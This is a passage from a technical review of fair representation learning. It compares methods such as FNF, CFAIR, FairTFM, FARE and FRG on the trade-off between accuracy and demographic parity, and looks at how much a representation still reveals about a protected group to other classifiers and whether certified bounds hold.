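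A single flow would not change the statistical distance between men and women, because it is invertible and a firm could turn any test on the original records into an equivalent test on the codes. Two flows, one for each sex, can give the same code to a man and a woman whose original records differ. Someone who knew the person's sex could still recover the record exactly. A firm that does not know the person's sex loses accuracy whenever people who share a code have different labels, so its accuracy depends on which people share a code.

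Training needs the probability density of the codes in each group. If $p_a$ is the density of group $a$'s original records, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of its codes:

$$\log p_{Z_a}(z) = \log p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The first term is the probability density of the original record. The second corrects for stretching, since points that a function spreads out become less dense. Suppose a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 for men and between 0 and 2 for women. If $f_0$ leaves the men's values unchanged and $f_1$ halves the women's, the women's density doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the two groups match exactly.

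Statistical distance is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so FNF uses the *symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Z_0}\big[\log p_{Z_0}(z) - \log p_{Z_1}(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Z_1}\big[\log p_{Z_1}(z) - \log p_{Z_0}(z)\big]$$

Each bracket measures how much more likely a code is in its own group than in the other. Training minimises $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{label}} + \lambda J$, where the fairness weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality implies that the statistical distance is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{J}$, so a $J$ of 0.04 guarantees a distance of at most 0.10. The owner can also use the same densities to find the best possible adversary without training one, but has to estimate $p_a$ from data.

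### Matching categories

The formula does not work for categorical records, which have no continuous density to transform. An invertible encoder can only rename categories, so the task is to choose which category among men should share a code with which category among women. Balunović and colleagues show that sorting each group's categories by probability and pairing them in order gives the smallest statistical distance between the two groups' codes.

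The earlier four-code example shows how sorting can affect accuracy. The percentages give the share of each sex with that code, followed by the share of those people who are high earners.

| Men's code | Women's code, paired by sorting | Women's code, another pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (40%, 80% high earners) | 1 (30%, 13%) | 3 (25%, 56%) |
| 2 (30%, 17%) | 2 (25%, 24%) | 1 (30%, 13%) |
| 3 (20%, 60%) | 3 (25%, 56%) | 4 (20%, 80%) |
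| 1 (10%, 10%) | 4 (20%, 80%) | 2 (25%, 24%) |
| Statistical distance | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| People classified correctly | 123 of 200 | 153 of 200 |

Both pairings lower the distance from 0.25 to 0.15, the minimum for any pairing. But sorting puts men who mostly earn a lot with women who mostly do not, and accuracy drops from 76.5% to 61.5%. The other pairing groups people with similar chances of earning a lot, and accuracy stays at 76.5%. An encoder for categorical data therefore has to use labels as well as frequencies. No pairing can bring the distance to zero unless the two lists of probabilities are identical.

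### Results on the five datasets

Balunović and colleagues turned Adult and COMPAS into categorical datasets and treated the other three as continuous. They also dropped columns to make the densities easier to estimate, keeping those needed for high accuracy.

On Heritage Health, FNF cut the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. On Crime, three points on its curve show the loss accelerating. The table compares these points with the highest accuracy that base rates allow at each distance, and with a crude alternative that takes the first model and replaces a random share of its codes with a blank.

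| Statistical distance | FNF accuracy | Ceiling from base rates | Random blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 0.53 | 83% | almost 100% | 77% |
| 0.23 | 69% | 87% | 62% |

FNF beats random blanking by six or seven points. Between the first two rows, accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each 0.01 of distance, compared with almost 0.5 between the last two.

The reliability of these comparisons depends partly on whether the accuracies that Balunović and colleagues report are plain or balanced. Their published code records both. Their 85.0% on Adult is almost certainly plain, because *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a plain accuracy of 85.6% for an ordinary network on that dataset. On Crime the distinction hardly matters.

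The paper is also unclear about what a positive label means on the Crime dataset. Its appendix implies that it means a violent crime rate above the median. But 71.3% of the whiter communities have a positive label, against 17.8% of the others, and whiter communities in this dataset tend to have less recorded violent crime, so the label probably means "below the median". Swapping the two labels would not change the base-rate gap or any accuracy.

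### What the base rates allow

A classifier with no demographic parity gap cannot exceed an accuracy of $1 - p\,\Delta_{BR}$, where $p$ is the smaller group's share and $\Delta_{BR}$ is the base-rate gap. The next table gives this limit for three of the datasets, along with the accuracy of assigning everyone the more common label in their group.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates of the two groups | 31.0%, 11.3% | 40.0%, 52.9% | 71.3%, 17.8% |
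| Smaller group's share | 33% | 49% | about 43% |
| Ceiling under exact parity | 93.6% | 93.7% | about 77% |
| Ordinary network | 85.0% | 65.3% | 85.5% |
| Guess from the group alone | 75.4% | 56% | about 76% |
| Constant classifier | 75.4% | 55.6% | 50.4% |

The COMPAS base rates come from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), which uses a slightly larger version of the data than Balunović and colleagues do. The Adult figures are from Zhao and Gordon. The Adult row in the FNF paper repeats the group base rates for Law School, which are inconsistent with the overall rate in that row.

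On Crime, any perfectly fair classifier must be at least eight points less accurate than an ordinary network. On the other four datasets (Law School, Health, Adult and COMPAS), the ceiling that base rates place on a perfectly fair classifier's accuracy is above what an ordinary network achieves, so base rates alone do not prove that fairness reduces accuracy.

The last two rows show why Crime is so different. Knowing only the kind of community raises accuracy from 50% to about 76%, and all the other information adds only another nine or ten points. Removing information about the kind of community to make the representation fair therefore removes most of the accuracy gained from the data. On Adult, knowing a person's sex does not improve a classifier's accuracy, because most men and most women have low incomes and the best guess for both is a low income.

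The shape of the Crime curve also fits this explanation. The ceiling starts to fall only when the distance drops below the base-rate gap of 0.535, close to where FNF's accuracy begins to fall steeply. Between distances of 0.53 and 0.23, the ceiling falls by 13 percentage points and FNF's accuracy by 14. This agreement could be partly luck, because there are only three data points, each with a margin of error of about four percentage points. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, by contrast, the ceiling falls by about five percentage points between the model with no adversary and the one with an adversary weight of 5, while accuracy falls by only 0.9.

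### Why Health loses accuracy below its ceiling

The ceiling assumes perfect knowledge of every label. A real classifier on Health starts with an accuracy of 80.1% and a large demographic parity gap of 0.39. According to Menon and Williamson's analysis, that starting gap is a better predictor of accuracy loss than the ceiling.

Suppose the smaller age group makes up a third of the records. Reducing the gap by 0.31 would then require changing at least 10% of all decisions. At that minimum, a net loss of 3.9 points in accuracy would mean that about seven in ten changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one and the rest corrected mistakes.

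This is plausible because older people are ill more often, so many features that indicate illness also indicate age. Noise in the labels reduces the loss but does not eliminate it.

The 3.9-point accuracy loss on Health also looks larger when compared with how much the features improve accuracy. An ordinary network beats the constant classifier by 12.1 points there, so FNF gave up about a third of that advantage. On Crime, the drop from 85% to 69% gave up a little under half. The two losses are closer by this measure than 3.9 and 16 points suggest, though FNF came much closer to parity on Health.

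### When the ranking of methods changes

A dataset can also change which method looks best. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, CFAIR, with LAFTR and others on Adult and COMPAS. CFAIR aims at equalized odds and at equal error rates, and it minimises

$$\text{BER}(\hat Y, Y) - \lambda\big(\text{BER}_{Y=0}(\hat A, A) + \text{BER}_{Y=1}(\hat A', A)\big)$$

Here BER, the balanced error rate, is the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. The guesses $\hat A$ and $\hat A'$ come from two adversaries, one for people with negative labels and one for people with positive labels. The encoder is trained to make both adversaries fail, so that people with the same label have similar representations across groups.

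If it succeeds completely, every downstream classifier satisfies equalized odds. The groups' overall rates of positive predictions may still differ, but by no more than the base-rate gap. Under exact equalized odds, the difference between the groups' error rates is

$$\Delta_{BR}\,\big|\text{FPR} - \text{FNR}\big|$$

where FPR and FNR are the overall false positive and false negative rates. Equal error rates therefore require only that these two rates be equal, or that the base rates be.

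On COMPAS, every method lost accuracy as the fairness weight rose, and CFAIR lost the least. On Adult, only CFAIR brought the two sexes' error rates together, while the others left a difference of about 0.12. But CFAIR also lost far more accuracy than a variant that used balanced error only for the adversaries.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the share of positive labels, which is 46.7% in COMPAS but only 24.6% in Adult. Minimising balanced error gives each positive more weight when positives are rare, and the best rule is to predict a positive label whenever a person's chance of having one exceeds that share. This threshold is close to the usual 50% on COMPAS but far below it on Adult, where a person with a 30% chance of high earnings is predicted to be a high earner, a prediction that will be wrong 70% of the time. Much of CFAIR's accuracy loss on Adult would therefore occur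 even without a fairness term.

CFAIR appears to have equalized error rates on Adult partly by predicting women's incomes less well. In Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained network, the two sexes' error rates add up to 0.275 and differ by 0.12, which puts the women's error at about 8%. If CFAIR's error rates add up to at least as much, equal rates mean an error of about 14% or more for both sexes.

### One model on 132 tasks

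Five datasets are a small sample for finding patterns. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested one method, FairTFM, on 132 tasks. A *tabular foundation model* is a network trained on a huge number of tables to make predictions about new ones. A user gives it labelled rows as context, and it predicts the labels of other rows in a single pass, without further training.

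FairTFM learned from 300,000 synthetic tables. For each one, the training procedure picked a random column as the sensitive attribute and removed it from the ordinary features. One part of the network predicted the label and another predicted the sensitive attribute. A *gradient reversal layer* flipped the training signal from the second part before it reached the shared encoder, so the encoder learned to make the sensitive attribute harder to predict. The context rows include the sensitive attribute, but the rows to be predicted do not.

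Of the 132 tasks, 120 come from the American Community Survey. They combine five questions (income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time) with three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. The other 12 use the Adult and COMPAS datasets, German credit records, diabetes patient records, bar exam results and celebrity photographs with descriptive labels. The table shows averages for the final version of each model.

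| Model | Accuracy, census tasks | Gap, census tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | Gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 77.0% | 0.121 | 79.3% | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 78.4% | 0.099 |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 75.2% | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, weight 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 | 73.4% | 0.021 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 70.8% | 0.011 |
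| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 | 73.7% | 0.045 |

The same change in setting can reduce the gap by quite different amounts on different data. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 25 lowers accuracy by a little over four points in both collections, but it reduces the gap about twice as much on the twelve other tasks (by 0.038) as on the census tasks (by 0.018).

FairTFM is less accurate than TabPFNv2.5 partly because it is a much smaller model. Kenfack and colleagues also trained a model of FairTFM's size without the fairness components, which is a better comparison. On ten tasks, this model's final accuracy was very similar to that of FairTFM with a weight of 0.7, but its gaps were larger. This suggests that the first reductions in the gap barely lowered accuracy.

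FairPFN, an earlier foundation model that targets a causal definition of fairness, compares better with FairTFM than the paper's summary implies. On the census tasks, it has a smaller gap than the final FairTFM with a weight of 25, at about the same accuracy. The plots in which FairTFM dominates FairPFN include versions of FairTFM saved during training, and Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among those versions would require validation data.

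The results also vary widely around the averages. At a weight of 25, the gap on the census tasks has a mean of 0.059 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Three random seeds are unlikely to produce a spread that wide, so large gaps probably remain on a minority of tasks. The paper gives no results for a constant classifier, so some of the small gaps could come from giving nearly everyone the same answer.

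AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and a constant classifier gets 0.5. On the twelve other tasks, FairTFM has an AUC of 0.803 with a weight of 0.7, the same as logistic regression, and 0.737 with a weight of 25. Its scores therefore remain informative even when its yes-or-no answers are nearly equal across groups.

Kenfack and colleagues also compared FairTFM with *exponentiated gradient*, a method that retrains an ordinary classifier under a fairness constraint. On the twelve tasks, exponentiated gradient cut the gap of XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, from 0.100 to 0.062 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.7%. FairTFM reached smaller gaps but was at least 2.5 percentage points less accurate. Oddly, the gap under exponentiated gradient hardly depended on the tolerance, and even a tolerance of 0.9, which permits almost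 any gap, gave 0.066. The constraint may not have worked as intended, so a better-tuned baseline might have done better at small gaps.

### FairTFM as an encoder

The network's internal description of a row can also serve as a representation. Kenfack and colleagues tested this on income data from Alabama, with sex, race and age in turn as the sensitive attribute. They trained three kinds of downstream classifier on the encoded records and compared the results with those from the original features and two older methods, including Zemel and colleagues'. With XGBoost as the classifier and sex as the attribute, FairTFM's fairness-accuracy frontier dominated that of Zemel and colleagues' method.

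XGBoost, trained to predict the sensitive attribute, had an average AUC of 0.783 on the original features and 0.746 on the encodings of the model without fairness training. On FairTFM's encodings with a weight of 25, its average AUC was 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. With a weight of 0.7, the AUC for predicting income was 0.805, against 0.834 for the original features, so most of the information about income survived at this lower weight.

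This makes FairTFM unusual among encoders, because one pretrained model can hide a different attribute for each dataset. It still needs labels for the context rows, so it does not help an office that does not know what its users will predict.

In the Alabama experiments, results also varied by attribute, even though the people and the label stayed the same. When Kenfack and colleagues used FairTFM as a predictor, it matched or beat the constrained classical models on equalized odds for sex. For race, all methods had larger gaps. For age, the classical models had the better trade-off on equalized odds, and FairTFM was competitive only on demographic parity.

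### How steeply accuracy falls

Liu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, with one penalty on five datasets and two attributes for each. They train an ordinary classifier and penalise the *Cauchy–Schwarz divergence* between the two groups' distributions of predictions, $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{CS}(p;q) = -\log \frac{\big(\int p\,q\big)^2}{\int p^2 \int q^2}$$

The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two distributions, treated as vectors. It equals 1, making the divergence zero, only when the distributions are identical. This normalisation makes the penalty less sensitive to differences of scale than some older penalties. The method produces a fair classifier rather than a representation for untrusted users, but it is useful here because the same method is applied to different datasets.

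The table compares each penalised classifier with an ordinary network. The last column divides the loss of accuracy by the reduction in the gap.

| Dataset and attribute | Gap before and after | Accuracy lost (points) | Points lost per 0.01 of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.165 to 0.024 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| Adult, race | 0.135 to 0.022 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.132 to 0.013 | 2.6 | 0.22 |
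| COMPAS, race | 0.172 to 0.018 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| ACS income, sex | 0.103 to 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| ACS income, race | 0.101 to 0.008 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ACS commuting time, sex | 0.083 to 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| ACS commuting time, race | 0.093 to 0.006 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| CelebA, sex | 0.517 to 0.010 | 13.1 | 0.26 |
| CelebA, age | 0.417 to 0.013 | 12.8 | 0.32 |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the label is whether an annotator found the person attractive. As with Crime, the labels split almost evenly, the ordinary network has a very large gap, and closing that gap removes about half of the network's advantage over a constant classifier. On the tabular datasets, the starting gaps are all below 0.18, and no accuracy loss exceeds 2.6 points.

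Among the tabular datasets, the starting gap does not reliably predict the loss in accuracy. On COMPAS, the starting gap is larger for race than for sex, but the loss in accuracy is smaller for race. Some of these differences are noise, since the standard deviation over ten data splits is often around one point. The loss of 0.2 points on ACS income, for example, is indistinguishable from zero.

The trade-off curves also bend at different accuracies on different datasets. With most of the older penalties, the gap rises abruptly once accuracy passes about 82% on Adult, 63% on COMPAS and 81% on ACS income. With the new penalty, this happens at about 85%, 65.5% and 81.5%. The improvement is smallest on ACS income, where the older penalties were already close to the accuracy of an ordinary network. A large loss of accuracy on one dataset can therefore come from the method, even when the same method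 does well on another.

### Rival explanations

Base rates explain the results on the Crime dataset well, because they make some loss of accuracy unavoidable and can be used to predict roughly where the trade-off curve bends. They do not explain the differences among datasets whose accuracy ceilings are far above what an ordinary network achieves. At least four other properties of the data could matter.

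Noise in the labels usually reduces the accuracy lost to fairness, because for more people either label is almost equally likely, and changing their predictions loses little accuracy. This could explain why accuracy on Adult falls so much more slowly than the ceiling. It also fits Crime, where an ordinary network predicts labels well and there are fewer such people. COMPAS fits less well. Its labels are very hard to predict, so fairness should reduce accuracy only slightly, yet with sex as the attribute, its accuracy falls more steeply than that of any other tabular dataset in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

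Proxies for the sensitive attribute, such as the percentage of white residents in Crime, reduce accuracy when they also predict the label, as alignment in Menon and Williamson's sense requires. A column that only reveals the group need not reduce accuracy, because FNF's encoders are already given the group, and the flows can match that column's distribution across groups while leaving the other columns useful. On Crime, the base rates show that group membership itself strongly predicts the label, so alignment is hardly a separate explanation for the lost accuracy. On Health, where the ceiling is uninformative, alignment is probably the main explanation.

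Small samples make fairness harder to learn and results noisier, but sample size cannot explain the overall pattern of accuracy losses. Liu and colleagues suggest that COMPAS is difficult because it has only 6,172 records, and Crime is smaller still, with 1,994 communities. Yet the largest losses in their experiments are on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs. Accuracy also falls more on Health than on Law School, although Health has over twice as many records.

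Preprocessing is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it can change a dataset's other properties. Kim and colleagues' ordinary network had an accuracy of 71.6% on ACSIncome, while Liu and colleagues' network reached 82.0% on data from the same survey with the same income threshold. After preprocessing, COMPAS has 405 columns in Liu and colleagues' version and 12 in Zhao and colleagues'. On Crime, researchers also decide how to divide communities into two groups, and a different rule would give different base rates and a different ceiling. The crime records may also reflect biased policing, which choosing different columns would not correct.

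Separating these explanations would require changing one property at a time. A researcher could add random errors to the Crime labels, remove the racial percentages, or train on a small sample of Health, and see how each curve changes. Kenfack and colleagues' 120 census tasks offer another way, since they vary the label, the attribute and the state independently. Plotting each task's loss against its base-rate gap, its starting gap and the accuracy of an ordinary model would show which best predicts the loss, but the paper mostly reports averages.

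## Whether the fairness score survives a different user or task

Most of the gaps compared so far were each measured with one of the researchers' own downstream classifiers, trained to predict a single label. A firm that trains a different classifier on the same representation, or predicts a different label, may get a larger gap. The choice of classifier can make a large difference. On the Adult data, new adversaries recovered sex about 85% of the time from a representation on which the original type of adversary did no better than chance.

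### Why one classifier gives too small a number

Apart from sampling noise, a gap measured with one classifier cannot exceed the statistical distance. In the four-code example, a trade-off curve would show the encoder at 0.15, the accurate classifier's gap, but an owner who does not trust the firms should use the statistical distance of 0.25 instead.

Tests with adversaries can also underestimate how much a representation reveals about sex. If an adversary reaches a balanced accuracy of 80%, the statistical distance is at least 0.60. But an adversary's failure is weak evidence that the distance is small, because a better adversary might succeed. Training the encoder against a small network makes this problem worse, since the encoder can lower its loss by hiding sex only from small networks.

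Balunović and colleagues show the problem on synthetic data with two clusters per group, where flipping the signs of one group's records perfectly hides which group each record belongs to. They trained an encoder against an adversary 100 times from different random starting points, and it rarely found a representation that hid the group. Their own method, FNF, did so reliably.

### New adversaries on the Adult data

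Balunović and colleagues then attacked three adversarially trained encoders on the Adult dataset. The table's third column shows the success of adversaries from the family used in training, and the fourth shows the success of adversaries from other families.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Sex recovered, training family | Sex recovered, new adversary | Upper bound for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
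| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| FNF | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

The new adversaries were ordinary. LAFTR was trained against a network with one hidden layer of eight units, and the new adversary had three layers of 200 units each. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the representation was enough, a technique Balunović and colleagues took from Gupta and colleagues.

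If these are balanced accuracies, MaxEnt-ARL's representation has a statistical distance of at least 0.70, although tests with its own type of adversary suggested zero. FNF's bound corresponds to a distance of 0.22. FNF's figures must be balanced, because always guessing "man" would give an ordinary accuracy of about 67%, which is above its bound. The other rows are less clear. Adversarial Forgetting's 66.7% is so close to the score for always guessing "man" that it may be an ordinary accuracy. MaxEnt-ARL's 85% is far above chance on either measure.

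The size of FNF's advantage is less certain. Each competitor ran at only one setting, and all three kept about 86% accuracy, so a larger fairness weight might have hidden more information about sex. That accuracy is also higher than the 85.0% an ordinary network reached on FNF's reduced version of Adult, so the competitors may have had more columns to work with and more information about sex to remove.

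FNF's bound is also conditional, because it holds for the estimated densities of the two groups' records, which may differ from the true ones. If each estimate is within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth in total variation, the true statistical distance is at most $\epsilon$ above the calculated one, but an owner usually cannot calculate $\epsilon$. Balunović and colleagues instead trained an adversary on the output of each of their models and found that the bounds held. This is reassuring, but the test again used only one kind of adversary.

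### Eight methods and an automated search

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger test, with eight methods on six datasets. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing records, and census incomes from Alaska and Hawaii. They picked those two states because race was much easier to predict there with complex models than with linear ones, which should make it hard to remove. For each method and dataset, they did the following:

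1. Split the data at random 15 times, and for each split search 100 combinations of settings for the one that best predicts the label, with the fairness weight at zero.
2. Retrain the model from scratch at fairness weights from 0 to 1.
3. Take the output of the second-to-last layer as the representation.
4. Run AutoML, software that searches over many kinds of model and their settings, to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, and score it on held-out records.

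The comparison took about 225,000 model fits, plus another 110,000 by AutoML. On most datasets the eight methods had roughly equal trade-off curves, but they differed greatly in how well AutoML could recover the sensitive attribute from their representations. At high fairness weights, AutoML fell close to chance with four methods: two variational ones, including that of Moyer and colleagues, and two that reduce each unit's output to a few possible values. It stayed well above chance at many or all weights with the other four, which were an adversarial network similar to LAFTR, a flow-based method, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, and Deep Domain Confusion, which penalises a distance between the groups. On COMPAS, the adversarial network had the best trade-off curve, but its representation still revealed race.

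Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this can happen because, when the label and the sensitive attribute are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also tends to have a small gap. A weak final layer can therefore produce a good fairness score while the layer below it, which the firms would receive, still contains information about group membership.

They also offer a theoretical reason why the second set of methods failed. Suppose a network has no randomness, and its activation function never gives two inputs the same output (the sigmoid is an example). If each layer keeps different records different, someone could in principle invert the whole network, so

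$$I(Z;A) = I(X;A)$$

where $X$ is the original record, $Z$ the representation and $A$ the group. Training could move men's and women's codes closer together, but it could not remove any information.

The theorem is narrower than Cerrato and colleagues' word for it, "impossibility", suggests. It holds only if the weight matrices keep different records distinct, and a matrix can break that condition by giving a column zero weight, which deletes the column. They list other exceptions: random noise, rounding to a few values, and activation functions such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. But in their experiments, even a ReLU version of the adversarial network did not consistently remove the information. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Three of the eight methods came from Cerrato's own group, and one of those was among the failures, which makes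 favouritism a less likely explanation for the results.

An AutoML search is a stronger adversary, but not necessarily the strongest possible one. Its failure against four methods is good evidence that an ordinary firm would fail too, but it does not establish an upper limit on the gap.

### How FARE calculates a certificate

Jovanović and colleagues get such a limit by restricting the encoder to a finite list of codes. The best adversary guesses, for each code, the group that is over-represented there, so with few codes the owner can find it by counting how many people from each group receive each code.

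FARE's encoder is a decision tree. Each split divides people by one column, for example by whether they work more than 40 hours a week, and everyone who ends up in the same leaf gets the same code. An ordinary tree chooses splits that make the labels within each leaf as uniform as possible. It measures this by Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive labels. FARE adds a second term:

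$$(1-\gamma)\,\text{Gini}_Y + \gamma\,(0.5 - \text{Gini}_A)$$

The first part of a leaf's score is small when the people in the leaf have the same label, and the second is small when the leaf contains equal numbers from both groups. With the fairness weight $\gamma$ set to 0.5, a leaf in which 80% are high earners and 80% are men scores 0.25. A leaf with 70% high earners and equal numbers of men and women scores 0.21, which is better, although its labels are more mixed.

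The leaves are easy to read. In a six-leaf tree for incomes across the US, for example, one leaf held every college graduate older than 24 who worked in management, business or science.

Once the tree is fixed, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is

$$\sum_i p_i \, \max\!\left(\frac{q_i(0)}{2q(0)},\; \frac{q_i(1)}{2q(1)}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people in leaf $i$, $q_i(a)$ is group $a$'s share of that leaf, and $q(a)$ is its share of the population. The owner knows none of these exactly, so FARE replaces each with a cautious estimate. It allows a 5% chance of error in total and divides it among three steps:

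1. Use the training set to bound the two factors $1/(2q(a))$ from above (0.5% chance of error).
2. Use a validation set, which played no part in growing the tree, to bound each group's share of each leaf from above (4%, divided among the leaves).
3. Use the test set to estimate how many people fall into each leaf, and add a margin for sampling error (0.5%).

The certificate is twice the resulting balanced accuracy, minus one. The first two steps use exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, and the third uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can differ from the true average. The only assumption they make about how the data are distributed is that the records are independent draws from one population.

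Take an invented tree with three leaves. The training set has 40,000 people, half of them men. The validation set has 6,000, distributed as follows:

| Leaf | Men | Women | Larger group's share | Upper bound on that share | After step 1's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 800 | 60% | 62.7% | 0.636 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 52.8% | 0.535 |
| C | 800 | 1,200 | 60% | 62.7% | 0.636 |

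Computed directly from the counts, the statistical distance is 0.133. For the certificate, the owner first allows for men or women being slightly rarer in the population than in the training set, which multiplies each bound by 1.014. If the 6,000 people in the test set also divide equally among the leaves, the average of the last column is 0.6024. Adding a margin of 0.0021 for sampling error gives 0.6045, so the certificate is 2 × 0.6045 − 1 = 0.209. With at least 95% confidence, no firm can produce a gap above 0.209, whatever it predicts. With ten times as many people in all three sets, the certificate would fall to about 0.157.

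Adding leaves makes the representation more useful but also increases the certificate, partly because each leaf then contains fewer people. In one series of trees with a low fairness weight, raising the maximum number of leaves from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2%. The measured gap fell from 0.081 to 0.058, which on its own would suggest that the larger tree was fairer, but the certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303.

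### Testing the certificate

On the Heritage Health dataset, a network trained on one FARE encoder's representation reached 79.3% accuracy with a fairness gap of 26.2%. The certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, including neural networks, logistic regressions, random forests and decision trees. They trained half for accuracy and half to make the gap as large as possible, as a firm might if it wanted to discriminate. Some of the classifiers trained for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, but all 24 stayed below 39.1%.

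FARE's certificate limits the gap between the two age groups in Health to 0.391, even if a hostile firm uses the representation, and FARE loses little accuracy. An ordinary network on the original records has a similar gap, about 0.39, but it is trained only for accuracy. A hostile firm with those records could treat the two groups almost completely differently, since Balunović and colleagues put the statistical distance between them at 0.99 before fairness training.

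FARE's most accurate models were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained on the original records, and its trade-off curves were about as good as those of FNF, FCRL and sIPM. It also trained in three seconds on Californian income data, while the other methods took between 19 and 57 minutes.

The 95% confidence level applies to a single encoder, so an owner who calculates certificates for dozens of trees on the same data and publishes the smallest can be less than 95% confident in it. The certificate also applies only to the population the data came from. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, the results got somewhat worse.

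### A limit chosen in advance

FARE's user trains an encoder and then finds out what it can guarantee. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* reverses the order with a method called FRG. The user chooses a largest acceptable gap $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$. FRG aims to ensure that

$$P\big(\text{some downstream classifier has a gap above } \varepsilon\big) \le \delta$$

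and it may answer "No Solution Found" if it cannot. It works in four steps:

1. Set aside a tenth of the training data.
2. On the rest, train a variational encoder that keeps as much of each record as possible while an estimate of its worst gap stays below $\varepsilon$.
3. Train a separate adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished representation.
4. Measure the adversary's gap on the data set aside, calculate a confidence interval, and release the encoder only if the whole interval is within the limit.

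FRG tests only one encoder per run. Trying new ones until one passed would eventually let an unfair encoder through by luck.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the records are independent draws from one population, the sample is large enough for a Student's t interval, and the adversary is the best possible. The third is the weakest because, although FRG trains its adversary separately and more thoroughly than LAFTR does, a firm with a better adversary could still exceed the limit. FARE doesn't need this third assumption. A version of FRG that replaced the adversary with a bound from mutual information didn't need it either, but the bound was so loose that the representations were of little use.

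The experiments compared FRG with six methods on Adult, Health and Californian incomes, using 20 training sets for each limit and a $\delta$ of 0.1. The sensitive attribute was sex on the first two and marital status on the third. FRG stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and found a solution at least 90% of the time. But with only 20 runs, even a method that never failed could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

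The competing methods were tuned on validation data to stay within the limit on the intended task. On test data for that task, LAFTR, MIFR, FCRL and CFAIR still exceeded it often, and they did so more often when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute. On the Health dataset, FCRL, CFAIR and LAFTR had the best trade-offs for predicting the Charlson index but consistently exceeded the limit on this adversarial task. The same was true of CFAIR on the income data. A ranking based only on the intended task would have favoured encoders that a hostile user could exploit.

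FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit, and its predictions were usually worse than FRG's. Part of that difference arises because FARE doesn't have to rely on an adversary.

Very strict fairness limits can prevent FRG from producing a useful representation. On Adult, with a limit of 0.035 and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, FRG either found no solution or produced representations that predicted income with an AUC of at most 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

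### When the firm predicts something else

A demographic parity certificate does not depend on the label, so it still holds when the task changes, but it does not guarantee accuracy on the new task. Jovanović and colleagues tested encoders on five new tasks on the Health dataset, each predicting whether a patient had conditions from a certain group. For each method, they reported the highest accuracy among representations on which the classifier's gap stayed within a limit.

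The table shows four of the five tasks. A dash means that no representation met the limit. The constant classifier's accuracy comes from *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same labels.

| Condition group | Constant classifier | Gap limit | FARE | FCRL | FNF | sIPM | FARE's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
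| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 0.20 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% | 76.6% | 0.72 |
| | | 0.05 | 72.1% | 71.4% | 71.7% | – | 0.43 |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 0.20 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 0.55 |
| | | 0.05 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 68.5% | – | 0.12 |
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 0.20 | 69.8% | 69.2% | 75.0% | – | 0.48 |
| | | 0.05 | 66.1% | 65.3% | – | – | 0.12 |
| MSC2a3 | 61.9% | 0.20 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% | – | 0.48 |
| | | 0.05 | 63.0% | – | – | – | 0.12 |

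At a limit of 0.20, some representations are clearly useful for tasks they were not built for, but the best method varies by task. At a limit of 0.05, the methods that meet it are less than two points better than giving everyone the same answer.

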